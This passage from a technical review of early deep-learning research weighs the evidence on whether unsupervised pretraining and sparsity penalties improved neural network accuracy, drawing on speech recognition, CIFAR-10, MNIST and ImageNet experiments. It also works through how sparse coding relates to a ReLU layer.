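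These networks were also far from the state of the art on photographs, with errors of about 50% on CIFAR-10. They did not use convolution, dropout, or altered copies of the training images. The results are good evidence about the ReLU, but they don't show how pretraining would have interacted with the other parts of a system like AlexNet.

### Speech recognition with hundreds of hours of labels

Speech researchers changed their minds in the same way at about the same time, with far more labels than MNIST has. In their systems, a neural network takes a short slice of sound along with its neighbors and estimates which of several thousand speech units the slice belongs to. A separate search turns these estimates into words. An older recognizer can align the recordings with their transcripts, which labels every slice automatically. At the usual rate of a hundred slices per second, 300 hours of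 speech yield more than 100 million labeled examples.

At the end of 2010, pretraining still seemed necessary. Yu, Deng and Dahl (2010), in *Roles of Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning in Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, called it crucial for training deep models. But they found that once they had enough unlabeled speech to set the starting weights, a moderate amount more made no significant difference, while extra labeled speech improved accuracy significantly. This suggests that pretraining mainly puts the weights into a usable state. If it worked mainly by teaching the network about the structure of speech, more unlabeled speech should have helped.

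Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, measured how much pretraining helped at different depths, using 309 hours of recorded phone calls. They compared word error rates, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. With two or three hidden layers, networks without pretraining did nearly two points worse than networks pretrained with restricted Boltzmann machines. With seven layers, the difference was only 0.3 points, and the pretrained network had an error rate of 17.1%. Even without pretraining, the seven-layer network was well ahead of a conventional system trained on the same recordings, which had an error rate of 23.6%, or 20.4% after adapting to each speaker.

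Deeper networks needed pretraining less in these experiments, the reverse of the pattern on MNIST. Seide and colleagues suggested that training a restricted Boltzmann machine relies on approximations whose errors add up from layer to layer. This could explain why pretraining became less useful with depth, but not why a seven-layer sigmoid network trained well from random weights when Erhan and colleagues couldn't train one with five layers. Seide's group had many more labels, which may be one reason, though the two groups' networks and data differed in many other ways.

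Seide and colleagues also tried building the network layer by layer using only supervised training. They trained a network with one hidden layer for one pass through the data, replaced its output layer with a new hidden layer and a new output layer, and trained again, repeating this until the network was deep enough. At seven layers, the error was 0.3 points lower than with restricted Boltzmann machine pretraining. So a network could benefit from growing one layer at a time without any unsupervised learning. They also saw a practical advantage in using the same algorithm for pretraining and final training, because they could concentrate on improving it.

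By 2013 some of the people who had made pretraining popular thought networks could do without it if there was a very large amount of labeled data. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) wrote in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that such networks could start from random weights, provided the weights were neither too large nor too small. They thought pretraining then served mainly to get the weights to about the right scale, which could be done more simply. They also recalled that the first successful recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Training had been too slow for anyone to run enough experiments to find out which parts of the recipe mattered.

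Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, likewise wrote that randomly initialized networks performed as well as pretrained ones given enough labels. They did not test this directly, but they trained networks on 300 hours of phone calls without pretraining. Networks with four hidden layers had a word error rate of 19.5% with tanh and 17.3% with ReLUs. The ReLU result is close to the 17.1% that Seide and colleagues got from seven pretrained sigmoid layers on the same test recordings, although the two systems processed the sound differently. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes the importance of pretraining as an early hypothesis, and notes that randomly initialized networks had since reached the state of the art on several speech benchmarks.

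### Pretraining combined with dropout and data augmentation

In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) ran the comparison on convolutional networks with ReLUs, which were much more like AlexNet. They tested pretraining alone and in combination with two other ways of reducing overfitting: dropout, and data augmentation with shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

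"An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances" describes a network pretrained as a convolutional autoencoder on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, and then fine-tuned on between 100 and 5,000 labeled images per category. At 100 per category, there were 50 pretraining images for every labeled one. At 5,000, both stages used the same 50,000 images, so pretraining added no new ones.

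With 50 unlabeled examples for every labeled one, a randomly initialized network trained without augmentation or dropout reached 44.3% accuracy. Pretraining alone added 4.09 percentage points, augmentation alone 2.67 and dropout alone 0.59. All three together added 15.86 points, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. So when labels were scarce, pretraining provided a benefit that augmentation and dropout did not, and the techniques were more effective in combination.

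The benefit shrank quickly as the number of labels grew. With a 1:1 ratio of unlabeled to labeled images, pretraining alone lowered accuracy by 0.67 points from a baseline of 80.2%. Paine and colleagues note that augmentation and dropout had an advantage in this comparison because they effectively create new labeled images, while the unlabeled set stayed at 50,000.

Another experiment in the same paper nevertheless found a small gain from pretraining at 1:1. There Paine and colleagues repeated a test that Masci and colleagues had run in 2011 with tanh networks. Following the earlier design, they trained on images with small shifts of 5%. The two sets of results, in percentage points of accuracy, are:

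| Labeled images per category | Unlabeled to labeled | Effect of pretraining alone | Effect with shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50:1 | +4.09 | +8.44 |
| 500 | 10:1 | not given | +3.66 |
| 1,000 | 5:1 | not given | +0.76 |
| 5,000 | 1:1 | −0.67 | +0.91 |

The shifted images probably explain the difference. At 50:1, pretraining and augmentation improved accuracy more together than separately, and a similar effect may have turned a small loss into a small gain at 1:1. But pretraining didn't help in a third comparison, which used all the labels, dropout and the fuller augmentation. Accuracy was 86.70% without pretraining and 86.44% with it.

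Chance may also account for much of this. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of around 80% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and different random starts add variation. None of the three differences at 1:1 is large compared with that. The safest reading is that pretraining had roughly no effect once every image had a label. The gain of 4 to 8 points at 50:1 is much too large to explain by chance.

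Paine and colleagues checked the result for scarce labels on STL-10, a dataset designed for testing unsupervised learning. They pretrained on 100,000 unlabeled images and fine-tuned on 1,000 labeled ones, repeating this with ten different labeled sets. With dropout and augmentation, pretraining raised the average accuracy from 62.01% to 65.88%, a gain of 3.87 points. Adding random color changes to the training images brought accuracy to 68.51% without pretraining and 70.20% with it, a gain of only 1.69 points. Altering the colors of the labeled images evidently provided some of the benefit of pretraining more simply.

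### Did labels or better starting points replace pretraining?

Pretraining's loss of advantage has two possible explanations, which roughly match the two explanations of why it had worked. If pretraining was a prior about which features are useful, labels gradually outweighed it, since a network with enough labels can learn useful features from them alone. If pretraining was a good starting point for a difficult optimization, researchers stopped needing it when they found other good starting points, or activation functions that made the starting point less important.

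Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the second idea mathematically for linear networks, which have no activation function between layers. In the simplest case each layer multiplies its input by a single weight, and training has to bring the product of all the weights to a target s. The error is

½(s − a₁a₂…aₙ)²

and the rate at which training changes the weight aᵢ is proportional to (s − a₁a₂…aₙ) times the product of all the other weights. Suppose there are five layers and the target is 1. If every weight starts at 0.1, the other four multiply to 0.0001, and at first the weights barely move. If every weight starts at 0.9, the other four multiply to about 0.66 and training gets going immediately.

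In a real network, each layer has a table of weights that stretches the signal in some directions and shrinks it in others. Researchers can choose the scale of random weights so that a typical signal keeps its length from layer to layer. But Saxe and colleagues showed that in a very deep network, such weights still shrink the signal almost to nothing in most directions and stretch it enormously in a few. Autoencoder pretraining largely avoids this problem because a network that has learned to reproduce its input roughly preserves the signal's strength in most directions.

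Random orthogonal weights do this too. They rotate or reflect the signal without changing its length, and generating them requires no data. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of different depths on MNIST, up to about 100 layers. Learning times with orthogonal weights and with pretraining were indistinguishable, and neither grew with depth. Pretraining was therefore unnecessary for fast learning in this setting. However, these networks had no ReLUs, and the result is about how fast they learned, not how well they classified new images.

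Saxe and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' experiments with nonlinear networks. In these, pretrained networks still learned faster than networks with carefully scaled random weights, with both ordinary gradient descent and more sophisticated methods. With good scaling and the better methods, networks without pretraining could eventually reach the same training error, but in some cases the pretrained networks did better on new data. As of 2013, Saxe and colleagues knew of no test of pretraining in AlexNet's setting. Paine and colleagues filled part of that gap a year later, but with 50,000 labeled images instead of AlexNet's 1.2 million.

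The idea that labels outweighed the prior fits much of the evidence. The benefit of pretraining shrank as labels increased, both in the ReLU networks on NORB and in the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Paine and colleagues used the same starting weights and activation function at every ratio of unlabeled to labeled images, so better optimization can't explain why pretraining helped at 50:1 and not at 1:1.

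Labels alone can't explain the difference between tanh and ReLU, though. With all 233,172 labels on NORB, pretraining lowered the tanh network's error by 1.63 points but did not improve the ReLU network, which had the same labels and unlabeled images. If the labels had outweighed the prior from pretraining, they should have done so in both networks. It seems more likely that the tanh network was hard to optimize, a problem that pretraining eased and ReLU mostly avoided.

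Pretraining probably served both purposes, and a different method replaced it for each. This would also explain why Erhan and colleagues still saw a benefit after 10 million examples. Their sigmoid networks may have needed help with optimization no matter how many labels they had. The closest test with ReLUs used NISTP, a dataset of 82 million distorted characters, and there pretraining made the ReLU network slightly worse. The comparison is loose because the characters, networks and training procedures all differed.

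The disagreement about the scale of the initial weights may have a similar explanation. Erhan and colleagues found that scale accounted for little of pretraining's benefit on MNIST, while Deng and colleagues thought it accounted for most of the benefit in speech recognition. Overfitting was a serious problem with 60,000 labeled digits, and pretraining could reduce it by acting as a prior, which random weights of the right scale could not do. Overfitting mattered less with hundreds of hours of labeled speech, so most of the remaining benefit came from scale.

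These results made it reasonable for a team with ImageNet's labels and a ReLU network to skip pretraining. They did not give that team a reason to drop sparsity penalties, because none of the experiments compared sparse with non-sparse pretraining. Erhan and colleagues used restricted Boltzmann machines and denoising autoencoders, and Seide and colleagues used restricted Boltzmann machines. Paine and colleagues used ReLUs and fixed all the biases at zero to keep their autoencoder from simply copying the image, and they state that they used no form of sparse coding.

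Glorot and colleagues used an explicit sparsity objective, an L1 penalty on the activations, at the same strength with and without pretraining. The ReLU network that did not need pretraining on NORB was therefore still trained with a sparsity penalty. In their 2013 overview, Deng and colleagues called pretraining unnecessary with enough labels, but they also listed a sparsity penalty on hidden activations among the regularization methods that were proving useful.

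## Experiments that varied sparsity itself

An image classifier can use a sparsity objective at three points. The objective can shape the features while an unsupervised method learns them. After the features are learned, it can determine the code for each new image, as in sparse coding, which solves a separate minimization for each one. Or it can penalize hidden activations while a network trains on labels. Many systems before 2012 used sparsity at more than one of these points, so their overall scores don't show where it helped. From 2011 on, several groups varied sparsity at one point and kept most of the system the same.

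### Plain convolution and sparse optimization at test time

Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit wrote in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (2011) that they knew of no experiment showing that sparse representations improved recognition over non-sparse ones. They built a simple system to test this. It converts an image to grayscale and whitens it, which removes correlations between neighboring pixels. It then applies about 50 small filters, makes the outputs nonnegative, pools them over small regions, compresses the result and passes it to a support vector machine.

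The experiment compared two ways of applying the filters. Plain convolution slides each filter over the image and, at each position, takes the inner product of the filter and the pixels under it. The sparse version starts from these outputs and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimize reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The filters and all later steps are the same in both, so any difference in recognition rate comes from the sparse optimization.

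On CIFAR-10, plain convolution did at least as well as the sparse version, whether the filters were learned, hand-designed or random. The same was true on Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs in 101 categories, with 15 or 30 training images per category. Strong sparsity penalties lowered the recognition rate steeply. Rigamonti and colleagues also added noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the recognition rates with learned filters, with the nonzero share of the code in brackets.

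| Noise added to the images | Plain convolution | Weak L1 penalty | Penalty ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 69.44% | 67.07% (58%) | 54.37% (11%) |
| Strong random noise | 60.30% | 63.54% (69%) | 59.94% (17%) |
| One random line | 48.53% | 47.00% (51%) | 31.75% (9%) |
| One to three random lines | 35.20% | 33.51% (49%) | 15.08% (9%) |

The slight noise had a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, so the top row is close to the result for clean images. In that condition, each increase in sparsity lowered the rate. With other penalties, the rate was 68.66% when 83% of the code was nonzero and 64.54% when 43% was.

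The exception was strong random noise, where a weak penalty raised the rate by more than three points. Random speckle doesn't match any filter well, so the optimization tends to remove it. Drawn lines, however, look much like the edges of objects. According to Rigamonti and colleagues, the sparse optimization concentrated on the lines and skipped the parts of the image that carried useful information. Standard test collections contain mostly clean photographs, so removing random noise had little effect on benchmark scores.

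A good reconstruction didn't guarantee good recognition either. Rigamonti and colleagues tried a second algorithm, matching pursuit, which builds the code by adding one filter response at a time. At the same sparsity, it reconstructed the images about as well as gradient descent, but its recognition rate was much lower. They suspected matching pursuit picked up details peculiar to each picture, which made images of the same category look less alike.

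They also found that the codes were no longer sparse after pooling. Pooling combines many neighboring values, and the result is usually nonzero if any of them is, so the classifier received dense input even when the optimization had produced a very sparse code. This weakens the common argument that sparse codes are easier for a simple classifier to separate, at least for systems that pool before they classify.

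The best version of Rigamonti and colleagues' system used plain convolution and reached 75.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best competing system they cite reached 78.9%, but it used color and was pretrained on 1.6 million images. The plain convolution baseline was therefore reasonably strong for its time, which makes it less likely that sparsity failed to help only because the rest of the system was poor.

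### A threshold in place of the optimization

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, reached a more favorable view of sparse coding the same year. Earlier comparisons had shown that sparse coding beat vector quantization, which assigns each image patch to a single dictionary entry. Coates and Ng tested whether the advantage came from a better dictionary or from a better way of encoding images with it. They filled 1,600-entry dictionaries in nine ways, then encoded 6-by-6-pixel patches from CIFAR-10 using each dictionary with several encoders.

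Their simplest encoder was the soft threshold. If c is the inner product of a patch and a dictionary entry, the encoder outputs

max(0, c − α) and max(0, −c − α)

where α is a fixed number such as 0.25. This is a ReLU with a constant bias. It is also what sparse coding gives when the dictionary has only one pattern, with α equal to half the L1 penalty's λ. With many overlapping patterns the two methods differ, because the soft threshold treats each pattern separately instead of solving for all the weights together.

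The table shows cross-validation accuracy for some of the combinations. The first column of results uses the encoder that normally goes with each dictionary.

| How the dictionary was filled | Usual encoder | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Patches picked at random from the images | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
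| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Vector quantization | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |

Vector quantization with its usual encoder was 6.5 points behind sparse coding, but the difference disappeared when both dictionaries used the same encoder. Coates and Ng concluded that the strength of sparse coding lay mainly in its nonlinear encoding, and that a soft threshold often provided the same benefit. On the test images, sparse coding for both the dictionary and the encoding reached 78.8% accuracy. Random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1%, although the threshold α was the only part of the features learned from the data. A threshold system with a larger dictionary of 6,000 entries reached 81.5%, the best result on CIFAR-10 at the time.

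These results count against iterative sparse coding more than against sparsity, because the soft threshold also sets weak responses to zero. The usual encoder for random patches and random numbers was the same formula with α at zero, which only separates positive from negative responses. Raising α improved accuracy by 2.1 points for random patches and 2.7 for random numbers. Discarding weak responses therefore helped in this system, though it mattered little whether a minimization or a threshold discarded them.

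Sparse coding had a clearer advantage when labels were few. On STL-10, with 100 labeled images per category, it reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for the soft threshold. On Caltech-101, with 30 labeled images per category and a dictionary learned by sparse coding, it reached 72.6%, compared with 67.7%. Part of the Caltech gap came from using the same threshold for every input, since a threshold adjusted for each input to keep exactly 20 nonzero values reached 70.1%. On CIFAR-10, Coates and Ng found that the two encoders performed almost identically when the classifier was trained on many labels, but sparse coding did much better with few.

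Pretraining also helped most when labels were scarce, and Coates and Ng thought that prior knowledge matters more when there are few labels. Abundant labels reduced the advantage of sparse coding but didn't always eliminate it. In their NORB experiments, which had 58,320 labeled training images, sparse coding still beat the soft threshold by 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the dictionary. They hadn't tuned the settings for NORB, which may explain some of the difference.

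### Why the two studies disagreed

Both studies used CIFAR-10, but suppressing weak responses helped in only one. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014), in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, looked for the reason by running Coates and Ng's code. They first confirmed the earlier finding by setting the threshold to zero, which lowered accuracy with 1,600 filters from 78.18% to 75.80%. Switching from color to grayscale lowered it to 74.08%, which explained why their own grayscale system had scored lower, but not why sparsity had failed to help it.

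They then suspected the way the two systems divided the image. Coates and Ng took a 6-by-6 patch at every pixel position and encoded each one separately. Most pixels therefore belonged to 36 patches, so the features described the same piece of the image many times. The convolutional system learned its filters so that their outputs together reconstruct one whole image, which leaves less repetition. If this repetition made thresholding useful, the benefit should disappear for patches that don't overlap.

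| Features | No threshold | α = 0.25 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping gray patches, 900 filters | 70.08% | 73.15% | 74.65% |
| Separate gray patches, 900 filters | 46.90% | 42.38% | 40.12% |
| Separate color patches, 300 filters | 56.57% | 58.08% | 55.39% |
| Overlapping gray patches, 25 filters | 54.39% | 53.28% | not given |
| Convolution on gray images, 25 learned filters | 61.57% | 15.87% | not given |
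| Separate gray patches, 900 filters, few labels | 32.51% | 34.48% | 35.75% |

The strongest threshold added 4.6 points with overlapping gray patches but subtracted 6.8 with separate ones. Rigamonti and colleagues concluded that sparsity helps when the features are redundant, either because patches overlap or because the data repeat information, as color channels do. They attributed the small gain with separate color patches to this second kind of redundancy. When features were not redundant, they saw no reason to run the optimization at test time.

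The comparison between overlapping and separate gray patches supports this well, because the two runs had the same number of filters. The table's other results are harder to interpret. Overlapping patches gained nothing from the threshold when there were only 25 filters, so overlap alone isn't enough. Plain convolution also applies every filter at every position, so its outputs come from overlapping areas too, but its runs differed from the 900-filter runs in filter number, filter size and pooling regions. The same threshold may also be much harsher in one system than in another. The drop to 15.87% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, suggests that α = 0.25 removed almost all the information the convolutional system could use.

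The threshold also helped when labels were scarce. In the bottom row of the table, it raised accuracy by 3.2 points with 500 labeled images per category, whereas it lowered accuracy with 5,000. Redundancy doesn't explain this gain, because the patches were gray and didn't overlap. Scarce labels and redundant features therefore seem to be separate conditions under which sparsity helps. With few labels but 90 filters instead of 900, the best threshold added only about 0.2 points, perhaps because a classifier with fewer inputs has less opportunity to overfit.

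Rigamonti and colleagues checked their main conclusion on an unrelated task, deciding whether each pixel of a retinal scan belongs to a blood vessel. Plain convolution again gave better results than sparse optimization with the same filters. They ran this comparison on only one scan, so it adds only a little to the evidence from CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101.

### Sparsity while learning the filters

Rigamonti and colleagues conclude in both papers that sparsity is important for learning good filters, even if it is unnecessary afterwards. They found that filters learned with an L1 penalty beat the alternatives, including when the system then applied them by plain convolution. The best penalty for learning was also much larger than any that was tolerable at test time.

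The experiments, however, compared the learned filters only with hand-designed and random ones. They included no filters learned by an unsupervised method without a sparsity term, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from sparsity and how much from learning. The advantage over good hand-designed filters was also small. In one typical setup, on whitened images, the learned filters had a recognition rate of 67.16% and the hand-designed ones 66.18%. Whitening raised the hand-designed filters' rate by more than 10 percentage points, many times the difference between the two filter banks.

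Coates and Ng's random patches come closer to the missing comparison, because they were not trained on any objective. With the soft threshold, they scored only 0.4 points below the dictionary learned by sparse coding, while random numbers scored 5.3 points below it. It seems that the filters had to resemble pieces of real images, and that a sparsity objective was one of several ways to get such filters.

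This may hold only for large dictionaries. With 1,600 random patches, some are likely to resemble almost any new patch, whereas 49 filters have to be chosen more carefully. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries. In *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2013), Thom and Palm used an earlier sparse coding method to set the starting weights of a network with 1,000 hidden units, then trained it on labels in the ordinary way. Its median error on MNIST was 0.91%, compared with 0.88% from random starting weights, so in this case starting from sparse features offered no advantage after training on labels.

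### Sparsity penalties in networks trained on labels

Most of the experiments so far concern systems that use labels to train only the final classifier. A deep network can use labels to train every layer, and Glorot and colleagues ran an early and unusually direct test of whether adding a penalty on the activations changes the outcome. They trained 200 ReLU networks on MNIST from random starting weights, with L1 activation penalties ranging from 0 to 0.01, and compared the test errors with the share of hidden activations that were exactly zero.

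Error stayed roughly flat as the share of zero activations rose from 70% to about 85%, and increased beyond that. The penalty therefore neither helped nor hurt accuracy much over a wide range. Glorot and colleagues expected some upper limit, because a network with too few active units has less capacity to represent its input.

In their better-known comparison of networks with and without pretraining, they fixed the L1 penalty's coefficient at 0.001. They said they included the penalty to guard against numerical problems, since ReLU outputs have no upper limit, and to make the activations sparser. A reader who used the paper as a recipe for purely supervised training would have kept the sparsity term.

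The paper's often-quoted sparsity figures show the combined effect of the ReLU and the L1 penalty, because the setup included both. On average, 83.4% of hidden activations were zero on MNIST, 73.8% on NORB, 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on NISTP. With random weights before any training, about half of the activations were zero.

Maas and colleagues measured natural sparsity without this complication, in speech recognition networks trained with no penalty of any kind. In the last of four ReLU layers, the average unit was active for only 11% of the inputs, so 89% of the activations were zero. The standard deviation between units was only 0.04, so the low average did not come from a few units that always respond and many that never do. Most units were active for a similar, small share of the inputs, as they should be in a sparse code. Training without a penalty thus produced a larger share of zeros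 than Glorot and colleagues got with one on any of their image collections, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

It's less clear that the zeros themselves were useful. Maas and colleagues also tried a leaky ReLU, which outputs 1% of a negative sum instead of zero and so produces almost no exact zeros. Its word error rate was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for the ordinary ReLU. Glorot and colleagues tested softplus, the smooth curve that never reaches zero, on NORB. As they sharpened the curve toward the ReLU, the test error fell from 17.68% to 16.54%, compared with 16.40% for the ReLU itself. Nearly all the improvement came while the outputs were still nonzero, so the shape of the function probably mattered more than exact zeros.

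### Gains from enforced sparsity on MNIST

Thom and Palm report the most positive result for sparsity in supervised training. They measured the sparsity of a layer's n activations by

σ(h) = (√n − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm and ‖h‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. If only one unit is active, the two norms are equal and σ is 1. If all units have the same value, their ratio is √n and σ is 0. Doubling every activation leaves σ unchanged, whereas it would double an L1 penalty. A network therefore can't increase its σ just by making all its activations smaller.

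They turned this measure into a constraint. The activation function replaced the hidden layer's weighted sums with the closest set of values that had a chosen σ. The training objective shifted gradually from reconstructing the digit to predicting its label. In some versions, they also made the connections sparse, so that each hidden unit depended on a limited number of pixels. They trained every network with 1,000 hidden units on the MNIST digits plus copies shifted by one pixel.

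| Sparse activations | Sparse connections | Median test error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.75% |
| Yes | No | 0.81% |
| No | Yes | 0.81% |
| No | No | 0.88% |

Thom and Palm trained each version 55 times and discarded the four best and four worst runs. The differences between versions were statistically significant at the 1% level, so they are unlikely to be due to luck, but they were small. Sparse activations alone reduced the median error by 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 test digits. Accuracy was about the same whether 5% or 50% of the units were active. Glorot and colleagues had also found a range of sparsity over which accuracy barely changed, and this result extends that range to sparser codes.

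Part of the gain may have other causes. The networks without sparse activations used tanh, which Glorot and colleagues had found to be worse than the ReLU on MNIST when neither had pretraining. These networks also had no reconstruction goal early in training. The result also depended on how Thom and Palm enforced sparsity. When they kept the largest activations and set the others to zero, a network that also had sparse connections had an error of 0.82%, no better than the 0.81% with sparse connections alone. They attributed the advantage of their method to its smoothness, so the improvement should not be credited to zeros in general.

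### Dropout compared with a sparsity penalty

*Dropout* (Srivastava, 2014) compared a sparsity penalty with other ways to reduce overfitting, including dropout, which AlexNet had used. It tested the methods on MNIST in a ReLU network with three hidden layers, tuning the strength of each on a separate validation set. The sparsity penalty came from Ng's lecture notes and applied to average activity. The baseline was an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights.

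| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty on the weights | 1.62% |
| L2 penalty and sparsity penalty | 1.55% |
| Upper limit on the size of each unit's weights | 1.35% |
| L2 penalty and dropout | 1.25% |
| Upper limit on weights and dropout | 1.05% |

Adding the sparsity penalty to L2 corrected seven more test digits, the same small gain that Thom and Palm found. Adding dropout to L2 instead corrected 37. Even a plain limit on the size of the weights worked better than the sparsity penalty. These results make the accuracy explanation more specific. The penalty reduced overfitting slightly, but by 2014 researchers had methods that reduced it several times as much and were about as easy to add.

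Dropout also made activations sparser, although the objective had no sparsity term. Srivastava trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 ReLUs, and applied dropout to one of them. The average activation was about 2.0 without dropout and 0.7 with it. With dropout, most activations were close to zero and very few were high. Individual hidden units trained with dropout responded to edges, strokes and spots, while those trained without it didn't seem to detect anything meaningful on their own. Dropout made restricted Boltzmann machines sparser too.

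ReLUs and dropout might therefore already provide much of the benefit of a sparsity penalty, which would help explain why researchers saw little need for one. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, because it includes no network with both dropout and a sparsity penalty, and the sparsity measurements come from autoencoders rather than classifiers. Dropout may also have worked for other reasons, with sparsity as a harmless side effect.

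### Activation penalties on ImageNet

All these experiments used small images or small datasets. In *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, Georgiadis (2018) tested sparsity at the scale of AlexNet by adding an L1 penalty on the activations of ImageNet networks. The purpose was to reduce computation, since some hardware can skip multiplications by zero. Georgiadis credited Glorot and colleagues with the idea and remarked that they had not fully explored the penalty's usefulness.

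The experiment started with networks already trained on labels and continued their training with the penalty added. One version of each network had a moderate penalty, and another was made sparser, which lowered its accuracy. The table gives the share of zeros, followed by the change in top-1 accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Original | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
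| Inception-V3 | 46% zeros | 66% zeros, +0.38 | 75% zeros, −6.82 |
| ResNet-18 | 39% zeros | 50% zeros, +0.21 | 66% zeros, −1.02 |
| ResNet-34 | 43% zeros | 53% zeros, +0.69 | 70% zeros, −5.53 |

The original networks (see their column) were naturally less sparse than the speech networks of Maas and colleagues, with more than half of their activations nonzero. The last few layers were typically very sparse, but the first few often had a large share of nonzero activations. So the ReLU had not made activations so sparse that a sparsity penalty was redundant. There was room for many more zeros, and adding some did no harm.

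Yu and Tian (2024), in *Dual sparse training framework*, repeated the test with three different penalties. The one they proposed charges each activation h

(1 + β)|h| / (β + |h|)

where β is a positive number. If β is 1, an activation of 1 costs 1 and an activation of 10 costs about 1.8, whereas an L1 penalty with the same coefficient would charge 10. Large activations cost little more than medium ones, so the penalty mainly discourages small nonzero values. With a very small β, it comes close to counting the active units.

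Yu and Tian trained existing networks for 20 more passes through the data. Their penalty raised the share of zeros in ResNet-18 from 41% to 68% and top-1 accuracy from 69.76% to 70.04%. In the larger ResNet-50, the share of zeros rose from 44% to 69% and accuracy from 76.13% to 76.63%. An ordinary L1 penalty gave slightly smaller gains, with 62% zeros in ResNet-18 and 66% in ResNet-50. The losses that Georgiadis saw at around 66% to 70% zeros therefore depended on the penalty and the training method. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the three penalties changed the accuracy of two networks by between −0.68 and +0.04 points.

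The ImageNet gains are consistent across networks and penalties, but they probably overstate the benefit of sparsity. Both papers compare the sparser networks with the originals, which had less training, so some of the 0.2 to 0.7 point improvement could come from training for longer. Both also apply the penalty only at the end of training, so the experiments don't show how it would affect a network from the start, when the features are still forming.

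Even at face value, these gains are small by the standards of 2012. Response normalization and averaging over ten crops had each improved AlexNet's top-1 error by at least twice as much. A team trying to win the contest had better uses for its time than tuning a sparsity penalty, particularly since too strong a penalty could lower accuracy by several points. The evidence fits the view that sparsity improved accuracy too little to be worth the trouble, and does not support the idea that moderate sparsity made networks worse. However, the researchers who left the penalty out of their ImageNet systems in 2012 could not have relied on these measurements, which came at least six years later.

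## What sparse coding costs to compute

A ReLU layer does a single calculation for each input. Sparse coding starts with the same calculation, then refines the result, usually over dozens of steps. Those extra steps account for most of its computation.

### A ReLU layer as the first step

A common way to compute a sparse code is iterative soft-thresholding. It is simplest when the activations in the code can't be negative, which also makes them comparable to the outputs of a ReLU. The code for an input x is then the h that minimizes

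½‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ, with every hⱼ ≥ 0

The sum equals the L1 norm because no activation is negative. The factor of one half makes the threshold for a single pattern λ instead of λ/2.

The algorithm starts with every activation at zero and repeats two operations:

1. Take a gradient step on the reconstruction error. The difference x − Wh is the part of the input that the code does not yet account for. The inner product of this remainder with each pattern gives the direction of the step, so h becomes h + tWᵀ(x − Wh), where t is the step size.
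2. Subtract tλ from every activation and replace negative results with zero.

Together they give the update

h ← max(0, h + tWᵀ(x − Wh) − tλ)

*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) describes the general version, which also allows negative activations and shrinks them toward zero. The step size has to be small enough for the process to converge. A safe choice is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, the table of inner products between patterns.

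In the first step h is zero, so the update reduces to

h = max(0, tWᵀx − tλ)

This is exactly a ReLU layer. Its weights are the patterns multiplied by t, and every unit has the same negative bias, −tλ. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) used this connection to explain the surprisingly good benchmark results of soft-threshold encoders, treating them as approximate solutions to nonnegative sparse coding. In *Is Sparsity Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2010) had similarly pointed out that plain convolution matches the first gradient step of their sparse optimization when the optimization starts from zero.

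### What the later steps add

An example with two overlapping patterns is enough to show the difference. The patterns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length one and have an inner product of 0.6. The input is the first pattern, and λ is 0.1. The largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is 1.6, so the step size is 1/1.6, or 0.625.

The input's inner products with the two patterns are 1 and 0.6. The first step therefore gives 0.625 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.5625 for the first activation and 0.625 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.3125 for the second. Both units are active, although the first pattern alone could reproduce the input.

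This code reconstructs the input as (0.75, 0.25), which leaves a remainder of (0.25, −0.25). The remainder's inner product with the second pattern is −0.05, so the second step lowers that activation and raises the first. The process continues like this:

| After step | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.6563 | 0.2188 |
| 3 | 0.7266 | 0.1484 |
| 8 | 0.8874 | 0 |
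| Full solution | 0.9 | 0 |

The first activation ends at 0.9 instead of 1 because of the penalty. The objective falls from 0.15 after one step to 0.095 at the solution.

In the later steps, the patterns compete. Once the first pattern accounts for the input, the second pattern's activation drops to zero. In a single ReLU layer, by contrast, each unit's output depends only on how well that unit matches the input, so similar units switch on together.

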